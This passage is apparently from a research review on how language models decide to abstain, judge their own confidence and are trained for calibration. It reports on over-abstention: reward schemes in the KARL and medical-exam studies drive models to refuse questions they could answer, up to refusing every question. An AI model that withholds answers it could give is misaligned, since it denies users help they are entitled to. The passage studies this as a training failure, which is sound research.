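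However, abstaining brought GPT-4o little benefit. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, 69.1% of the answers it gave were right, but it answered only 30% of all questions correctly. It would probably have got about 60% of the questions it skipped right. The instructions encouraged this caution because they included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one.

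GPT-4o's confidence signal was much better than this, with an AUROC of 0.90 on separate questions. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, strictly applying a confidence threshold at that AUROC would make about 94% of the answers right at the same coverage. The model's abstentions follow its confidence only loosely, so much of the information in the signal goes unused.

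Kumaran and colleagues found direct causal evidence that confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its average hidden states on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence. In a statistical breakdown, changes in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and changes in how the model used confidence to decide whether to answer accounted for 26%.

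The 67% is weaker evidence than it seems. "Confidence" in this analysis means the probability of the best answer minus the probability of the abstention option, and the steering direction came from the same difference. Raising the probability of abstaining will obviously make a model abstain more. The earlier test avoids this problem because the researchers recorded confidence before offering the option to abstain, but it shows only that confidence predicts abstention, not that it causes it.

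Steering also had a much larger effect on how often Gemma abstained than on how well it chose when to abstain. When it answered 93% of the questions, 53.7% of its answers were correct, and when it answered a third, only 59.2% were. Its hidden states just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers accounted for both forms of confidence, any remaining information about correctness in these states did not help predict abstention. Gemma evidently acted on its confidence, but that confidence gave it no special knowledge of whether its answers were correct.

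In a final test, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but their actual cutoffs differed from it. With the threshold at 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident, although the instruction called for an answer. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction and needed a reworded one.

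### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Questions with no available answer should be the easiest cases for abstention, yet models often answer them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide between answering and abstaining. Just before a model writes its first token, it has a raw score for every possible token. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", and the rest begin an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

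Δ(x) = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token).

A positive margin favours answering. In one unanswerable example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning the best answering token was about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81 across three sets of questions and ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than knowledge, because the model has information indicating that it shouldn't answer but answers anyway.

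The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, which are its attention heads and the processing blocks between them. To find the components that matter, the researchers gave each one a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (on) and left the rest of the model unchanged:

1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
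2. Starting from this result, they added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed count as abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the first result, they added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open count as commitment-promoting.

The remaining gates followed the pressure. The components with a definite role form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2% to 12% of each model's components. Components that promote commitment tended to come in earlier layers than those that promote abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the model builds up a tendency to answer, which a later correction is often too weak to reverse.

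Their experiments suggest that the later components, which promote abstention, work like a threshold that makes the model more cautious about all questions, while most of the information about which questions are answerable lies in the commitment-promoting components. Removing the abstention-promoting components lowered the AUROC for how well the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions by only 0.03 on average, while removing the commitment-promoting ones lowered it by 0.17. Moderately amplifying the abstention-promoting components cut wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones.

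Nguyen and colleagues lowered both error rates by making better use of this information. They trained a small network to decide whether to abstain, using the contributions of the circuit's components. Correct decisions rose by 12.2 percentage points to 81.4%, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The network needed only 500 training questions from each set, and the language model didn't change. It also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two further sets of questions.

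Much of the gain doesn't require finding the circuit. HaMI, an existing detector that reads whole hidden states, decided correctly about 79% of the time after training on the same data. However, a network of the same kind using randomly chosen components from outside the circuit did no better than the original margin.

The study also leaves the knowledge boundary largely untested. One set of unanswerable questions has no definitive answers, and the other two come with texts that lack the necessary information. As with SelfAware, the right decision is therefore the same for every model. Nguyen and colleagues say they don't address wrong answers to answerable questions, so a model could pass every test and still confidently say that Obama was born in Chicago.

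### Shared directions for abstention

Models abstain for several reasons, which may all share some internal mechanisms. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge, and harmful requests. For each reason, they wrote 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant words. For example, one prompt might ask who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the other who wrote the made-up novel *Starlight Reverie*. As in the simplest probes, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states gives an abstention direction.

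Adding these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, including on questions it should have answered, and subtracting them made it abstain less. Directions computed from closely matched pairs had larger effects than those computed from unrelated sets of prompts, which also differ in topic and style.

The directions for missing knowledge, ambiguity and harm overlap slightly. The cosine was 0.19 between missing knowledge and harm, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm, whereas two random directions in 2,560 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The overlap also affects behaviour. Subtracting the direction for harmful requests made the model stop expressing doubt about a fictional film character and invent an actress who had played her. Trying to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore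 make it hallucinate more.

Itai and colleagues tested only two small models, and all their examples of missing knowledge used fictional names. Their direction may therefore detect unfamiliar names, as Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" direction does. They did not test it on real subjects for which the model lacks a particular fact.

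## Training models to abstain without making them more knowledgeable

If self-assessment is separable from knowledge, training should be able to improve how well a model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones without changing its accuracy. The improvement should also carry over to subjects the model knows little about. A lower error rate isn't enough to show this, because a model can also make fewer errors by abstaining at random.

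R-Tuning, a method from 2023, is the usual starting point. Developers ask a model questions with known answers, then train it to give the correct answer where it seemed to know it and to say "I don't know" where it didn't. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 41% to 57%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 39% to 25%. On a multiple-choice science exam that wasn't part of the training, it abstained on 88% of the questions. It got 84% of the rest right, compared with 82% when it had answered nearly everything, so its abstentions on this exam were hardly better than random.

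### Three rewards for honest confidence

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, with rewards instead of example replies to imitate. They used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and compared three designs.

In the simplest design, the prompt states a confidence threshold t, chosen at random for each problem, and an error is penalised by t/(1 − t) points, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

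Wu and colleagues blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The training algorithm may also reduce the effect of the penalty's size. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to the same prompt and normally scores each one by its difference from the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, it has two reward values, and the division makes a penalty of 9 points count as much as a penalty of 1. The size of the penalty then matters only in groups that contain right answers, errors and abstentions.

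In their second design, the prompt has no threshold. The model answers every problem and states a confidence p, and the system withholds the answer if p is below t. Wu and colleagues derived the reward by averaging over all possible thresholds. They first rescaled the rewards at each threshold to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The system gives the answer at thresholds up to p and withholds it above p. If every threshold is equally likely, the average reward is

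right answer: ∫₀ᵖ 1 dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = 2p − p²

wrong answer: ∫₀ᵖ (−1) dt + ∫ₚ¹ (2t − 1) dt = −p².

With v equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases fit a single formula:

reward = v − (p − v)².

The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence p. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the true chance of being right is c, the expected reward is 2cp − p². This peaks at c² when p = c, so the model earns more by stating its confidence accurately and by solving more problems. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a logarithmic penalty instead.

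The third design uses PPO, another common training algorithm, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward a response will earn. Wu and colleagues use the critic's prediction at the end of the response as the model's confidence, so the model doesn't have to state it. The critic is less useful for locating a mistake, because its prediction falls when a solution runs into a contradiction, not at the earlier step that caused it.

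### What the score of 0.806 measures

Wu and colleagues' main measure compares a model's ratio of right to wrong answers when it can abstain with its ratio when it answers everything. They calculate the first ratio from the numbers of right and wrong answers averaged over all thresholds, divide it by the second, and take the logarithm. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, their small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207.

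The measure has a simpler form. An answer with confidence p is given at a share p of all thresholds, so averaging over thresholds weights each answer by its confidence. The overall accuracy then cancels, leaving

gain = ln(average confidence in right answers / average confidence in wrong answers).

A gain of 0.806 means that the small model was on average 2.2 times as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones. For GPT-5 the factor was 1.2.

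This gain doesn't measure calibration, because halving every confidence value leaves the ratio unchanged. It depends on more than discrimination. A model that reports 90% on every right answer and 80% on every wrong one gains 0.12, while one that reports 2% and 1% gains 0.69, although both separate right from wrong perfectly. Accuracy cancels in the formula but still affects the gain, because a calibrated model that is usually right has to report fairly high confidence in its errors. If two perfectly calibrated models each have two confidence levels and an AUROC of 0.8, the one that answers 40% of problems correctly gains 0.85 and the one that answers 70% correctly gains 0.52. GPT-5's higher accuracy therefore put it at a disadvantage.

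The other measures on BeyondAIME give a clearer picture. Calibration error here is a smoothed average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Gain | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.084 | 0.715 | 0.632 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 36.1% | 0.101 | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.802 | 0.902 | 0.177 |
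| Brier-type reward, confidence multiplied over steps | 38.5% | 0.806 | 0.883 | 0.166 |
| Logarithmic reward | 36.4% | 1.097 | 0.854 | 0.174 |
| Critic's prediction | 38.7% | 1.202 | 0.881 | 0.061 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.207 | 0.706 | 0.160 |

The logarithmic reward gave a higher gain than the Brier-type reward but a lower AUROC, so which training worked best depends on the measure. GPT-5 was slightly better calibrated than the small model with the highest AUROC, but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 had no special training for this task, and its errors were on a harder selection of problems.

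It is fairer to compare the versions of the small model with each other. Replacing the reward for right answers alone with the Brier-type reward raised the AUROC from 0.786 to 0.902, while accuracy stayed about the same on a test where each problem counts for a whole percentage point. On two easier competition sets, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96 and from 0.89 to 0.95, with no loss of accuracy. The model therefore passes the first part of the test in mathematics.

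### From mathematics to SimpleQA

Wu and colleagues tested the model trained on mathematics on the factual questions of SimpleQA. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.704, up from 0.561 before training. Its accuracy fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, so new knowledge can't explain the improvement. They conclude that calibration is a skill "independent of factual knowledge".

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some discrimination carried over. Calibration remained very poor. The calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, so the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 46 percentage points on average. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451, but Gemini was also badly calibrated on these questions. The model's Brier score was 0.341, whereas reporting 5.8% confidence in every answer would have given a better score of 0.055 without any knowledge of which answers were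 right.

The model's lack of knowledge also limits how useful its confidence scores are. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a model with this AUROC and accuracy that answered only the tenth of questions it was most confident about would still get about 84% of them wrong.

The result also does not show that the model learned anything new about its limits. Before training, its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but its hidden states may already have distinguished them, as they do in other models. Training on mathematics could have taught it to express that distinction in words. A probe on the original model would have tested this, but Wu and colleagues did not report one. The improvement is useful either way to a developer who needs the model to state its confidence.

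### How rewards erase abstention or make it universal

Most developers reward a model only for right answers. Gao and colleagues show how this affects abstention. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions after different kinds of training.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, told to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
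| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model gave many more right answers but stopped abstaining entirely. The three-way reward prevents this but can cause the opposite failure, where the model abstains on everything. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong whenever it tries to answer them, so most groups containing both answers and abstentions have no right answers. Abstaining earns an above-average reward in these groups, so the model becomes more likely to abstain in general, including on questions it could answer. In one setting, it soon abstained on every question. All the responses in a group then earned the same reward, which gave GRPO no training signal.

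Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, rewards abstention only if none of the sampled answers to a question is right. In the first stage, half the questions use the right-or-wrong reward, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to withhold them. If all questions use that reward, the model stops abstaining, and the second stage can't bring abstention back because there are no abstentions left to reward.

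The second stage cut errors from 31.4% to 16.7% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 50.6% to 42.7%. If nothing else changed, about a third of the newly withheld answers would have been right. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lost almost twice as many right ones. KARL's rule is a crude measure of knowledge, since it penalises abstention even when the model gets a question right only once in eight tries.

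In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions. A right answer earned 1, an error earned −1, and an abstention earned r, which they varied. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The last two columns show the percentages of right answers, errors and abstentions.

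| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Granite 3.3, 2 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, never abstaining is the right policy, because even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being correct. But at 0.3, Granite should not have abstained on every question, because the ones it answered when the reward was 0 would have earned an average of about 0.43 points each, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. Training therefore made it abstain more than the reward justified. These figures are rough, since the test set had only about 100 questions.

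Before training, Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics, so it rarely earned the reward for abstaining, and by the end of training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues tried teaching it to abstain by imitation before rewarding it for abstaining. Labelling a random 30% of examples "I don't know" prepared the model better than using R-Tuning's labels. They attribute the difference to the larger share of abstentions (about 60%) that R-Tuning produced.

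### Separating the two learning signals

Right-or-wrong rewards also raise confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from 88% to above 98% when it was trained on mathematics with such rewards. Adding a calibration term to the reward, as Wu and colleagues did, is the obvious fix, but Ma and colleagues found that it can reduce accuracy. On the 2024 AIME competition problems, a model trained with RLCR, which subtracts a Brier score from the reward, solved 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for one trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

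They attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which each goal would adjust the model's weights. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, making them more likely also raises average confidence. Calibrating an overconfident model requires lowering its confidence, so the two adjustments oppose each other.

The proof, however, holds accuracy fixed when computing the calibration gradient, although a model can also become less overconfident by getting more answers right. In the proof's setting, the conflict disappears if the objective is to minimise the squared gap between average confidence and average accuracy, and the gradient accounts for changes in both. This is because a step towards more right answers raises accuracy at least as fast as confidence.

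Separating the reward for correctness from the reward for calibration helped, whatever caused the loss of accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, the model writes its solution and then its confidence. The correctness reward changes only the probabilities of the solution tokens, and the calibration reward changes only those of the confidence tokens. The confidence target combines whether the solution is right with the share of right solutions in its group. Averaged over five sets of problems, accuracy was 60.8% with the separation and 57.3% without it, while calibration error was 0.128 with it and 0.258 without. Wu and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy with a combined reward, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

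### Abstention without training to abstain

A model trained to abstain often learns to answer better at the same time, which makes it hard to see what the abstention training contributed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separated the two effects. If c is coverage and r₀ is the error rate when the original model answers everything, then

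selective risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong. A is the number of errors that training corrected, minus the number it introduced, as a share of the questions answered. Suppose r₀ is 40%, the system answers half the questions, and 70% of those it withholds would have been errors. If training doesn't change the answers, A is 0 and the selective risk is 80% − 70% = 10%. If A is 5%, the risk falls to 5%.

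Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL, which uses the three-way reward, with the unchanged original model, whose least confident answers they withheld until its coverage matched TruthRL's. They measured confidence by semantic entropy, which is how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. Averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions, 84.3% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, against 84.6% for the original model. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers (A averaged 5.1%).

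Zhang and colleagues then trained models only for accuracy and used a probe to choose which answers to withhold. When the methods answered the same share of questions, the average error rate on those answers was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. Even without further training, the original models beat R-Tuning by 5.4 points when semantic entropy was used to choose which answers to withhold. A developer can also change the share of questions answered at any time by adjusting the probe's threshold, whereas retraining TruthRL with abstention rewards from −0.5 to 0.5 usually changed that share by less than 5 points.

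The two abilities aren't entirely independent, since accuracy training often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, especially in Llama. But a probe retrained on the new hidden states largely kept its ability to pick out errors.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, kept the answers fixed. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each and marked the 8,000 answers. They used these marks to train a selector, a lightly modified copy of the same model that judges whether a proposed answer is right. They compared it with the original model's P(True), adjusted for calibration, at confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%. On new trivia questions, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among given answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

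The selector passes the first part of the test more clearly than any model trained to answer and abstain together, because it can't improve the answers. Its AUROC was 0.852, up from 0.779. Using the same 8,000 marks only to rescale P(True) brought no improvement, so the selector's gain came from better ranking.

Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself to choose between an answer and "I don't know", in twelve runs with four variants of the reward scheme. None of the changes they compared gave a consistent improvement. These runs took about 24 hours in total, while the three selector runs took under four, including the time to prepare the answers. Because the budgets weren't matched, this result doesn't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning.

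The selector again transferred partially. Without any new training, it had an AUROC of 0.787 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.648 for P(True). But 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, too many for the stated thresholds, and it scored slightly below a program that always abstains. Its ranking transferred better than its confidence levels, as with Wu and colleagues' model on SimpleQA.

### Obeying a stated threshold

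A model with good self-assessment could still ignore the scoring rule it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the stated thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Also telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

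Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the same line in place reduced abstention by 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that the apparent obedience was not a response to the threshold itself. Without the line, a higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have increased it. The worst version treated 40% of questions inconsistently, for example by declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one, which no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify.

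Poor self-assessment alone can't explain these failures. Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They still averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some relied partly on their own judgement of the answer instead of the probability supplied.

Training on stated confidence thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, using the model's own recalibrated P(True) to decide which response was right. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it had not seen in training. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. After training at four thresholds, the model correctly answered fewer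 questions as the threshold rose, but the same request still stopped it from abstaining.

OLMo may have learned which questions are hard for models in general rather than the limits of its own knowledge, since training on labels based on another model's knowledge worked about as well as training on labels based on its own. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own labels worked better.

Comparing P(True) with the threshold outside the model guarantees that coverage never rises when the threshold is raised, but it doesn't guarantee that the system is useful. When Moon calibrated P(True) on trivia and applied a 75% threshold to questions about less familiar subjects, the system did worse than if it had always abstained.

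### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent acts over many steps and may need to stop or ask for help before it fails. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete its task, rewarding estimates that matched the eventual outcome. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, four versions of this reward cut calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks.

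Much of this gain came from learning the base rate, the overall frequency of success. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts last longer. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to this rate. Always reporting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents did little better, scoring between 0.044 and 0.054.

They did get better at predicting which tasks would succeed. The AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training only on the format of the confidence statement produced no such gains.

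Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. Training brought no detectable improvement here, though only 15 to 20 tasks per agent had both outcomes. The agent had become better at recognising tasks it tends to fail, which is enough for deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but not detectably better at noticing when a particular attempt was going wrong.

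In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, one reward did improve the comparison within tasks during the first few steps. But the agent's success rate also rose there, from 15% to 26%, so that experiment doesn't separate better self-assessment from greater ability.

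## Whether self-assessment improves with model size and accuracy

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same skill as giving it. For example, people who don't know the rules of grammar write incorrect sentences and can't see what is wrong with them. In tests of humour, grammar and logic, the bottom quarter of participants scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) cites this work as a reason to test whether a language model's honesty about its limits depends on its ability. If the argument holds for language models, self-assessment should improve with accuracy.

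Critics replied that much of the pattern could be a statistical artefact. If everyone guessed the 62nd percentile regardless of their score, the bottom quarter, whose average percentile is 12.5 by definition, would overestimate itself by about 50 points, and the top quarter would underestimate itself by about 25. Weak performers would then seem much worse at judging themselves than strong ones, even though nobody had any self-knowledge. A better test is whether weak performers are worse at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones.

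### Allowing for task performance

AUROC measures exactly that, but on questions with two possible answers it tends to rise with accuracy even when self-assessment is as good as it can be. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such choices, explains why. It assumes that each question gives the system some evidence, a number x. For questions whose answer is "yes", x follows a bell curve with a higher centre than for questions whose answer is "no". The system answers "yes" when x exceeds a cutoff. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is

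d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of "yes" questions that the system answers "yes", the false-alarm rate is the share of "no" questions that it answers "yes", and z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. An ideal judge bases its confidence on how far x lies from the cutoff, which uses all the evidence available. With the cutoff halfway between the centres, its AUROC still depends heavily on d':

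| d' | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction based on meta-d', the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' gives the M-ratio. If a system has a d' of 2 but its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d' of 1, its M-ratio is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answer. The ratio can exceed 1 if more evidence arrives after the answer.

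In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the measure to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so no model's confidence ratings used all the evidence available for its answers.

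AUROC would have given a different picture. Its rank correlation with d' was 0.9, and it differed between tasks for GPT-5 even though GPT-5's M-ratio did not differ significantly. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d' was more than twice that of either rival, but its lead in M-ratio was too uncertain to count as a practical difference. Greater skill at the task therefore brought no clear gain in how efficiently the model judged itself. (The M-ratio may not be fully independent of task performance either, as Servajean and Servajean acknowledge.)

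### Open-ended questions

An open-ended question such as "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" has no "yes" or "no" answer, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d'. Some researchers instead treat right and wrong answers as the two kinds of question. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of correctness and confidence, which forces their ratio close to 1 however good the self-assessment is.

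Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about correctness the confidence score removes:

meta-I = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct).

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I is the average reduction in that uncertainty from seeing the model's confidence score. If 40 of 100 answers are right, H is 0.97 bits. If the model is right on 70% of the 50 answers it is more confident about and on 10% of the other 50, the remaining uncertainty averages 0.68 bits, so seeing the confidence score removes about 30% of the uncertainty.

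The study compared four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions and measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0% | 0.792 | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% | 0.833 | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.7% | 0.760 | 15% |

Gemma was the most accurate model overall, but its confidence was the least informative about which of its answers were right. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, the Llama chat model was more accurate than Gemma, at 82.8% against 80.1%.

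Four models are too few to establish that self-assessment gets worse as knowledge increases, though the table might suggest it. The rank correlation between self-assessment and accuracy is −0.80, but a third of all possible orderings of four models give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. On Natural Questions the correlation was zero.

Earlier versions of the study reported a perfect inverse ranking, which Cacioli withdrew after finding a fault in the marking. The automatic marker often rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from the most informative to the third most informative. The same mistake can affect any comparison between a model that gives long answers and one that gives short ones, because confident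 right answers that the marker rejects look like poor self-assessment.

A comparison within each model is better evidence that knowing the answer and recognising the boundary of one's knowledge are separate abilities. Choosing words more randomly lowered accuracy in all four models, but in three of them it barely changed how much uncertainty the confidence score removed.

### Larger and smaller models side by side

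Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that self-assessment improved with size in one family of models. Later comparisons are less clear. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, compared five models on questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and medicine (MedMCQA). They tried nine ways of scoring confidence, including P(True). Each cell gives the best accuracy and the best AUROC any method achieved.

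| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (size undisclosed) | 74%, 0.71 | 64%, 0.62 | 45%, 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64%, 0.69 | 65%, 0.65 | 44%, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62%, 0.73 | 52%, 0.69 | 32%, 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 (about 4 billion) | 51%, 0.73 | 42%, 0.70 | 21%, 0.70 |
| Ministral 3B | 40%, 0.62 | 36%, 0.72 | 22%, 0.74 |

Accuracy falls by about half from the top of the table to the bottom, while AUROC shows no trend. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the results inflates every model's AUROC, but larger models have no advantage with P(True) alone either. On MMLU, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-4.1 and 0.67 for Ministral. It was no better than guessing for GPT-OSS-120B, whose token probabilities ranked its answers much better.

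An equal AUROC doesn't make the small model equally useful. Ministral has a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on medical questions. But if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about half of the answers in Ministral's most confident tenth would be right, compared with about 71% for GPT-4.1.

Two other studies cover different sizes of Qwen2.5, which removes differences between model families. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small models, five of them from this family, to state their confidence. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) studied whether a model could keep its answer when other models wrongly disagreed with it. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the original was right, so a model needs self-assessment to determine when to keep its answer. Hu therefore looked for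 the best available signal of correctness among stated confidence, token probabilities and hidden states.

In the table, the middle columns are Shen's results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and the last column is Hu's.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | – |
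| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | about 0.5 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | – |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 0.78 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 0.73–0.77 |
| 32 billion | – | – | – | 0.76–0.83 |
| 72 billion | – | – | – | 0.81 |

Larger models are much better calibrated, but Shen shows that this doesn't require self-knowledge. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows as accuracy rises towards that range. Critics found the same artefact in Kruger and Dunning's results, where everyone gives much the same estimate and the weakest performers therefore look the most overconfident. Discrimination improved somewhat with size in the Qwen models, but not in every family. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, where 0.5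 is chance.

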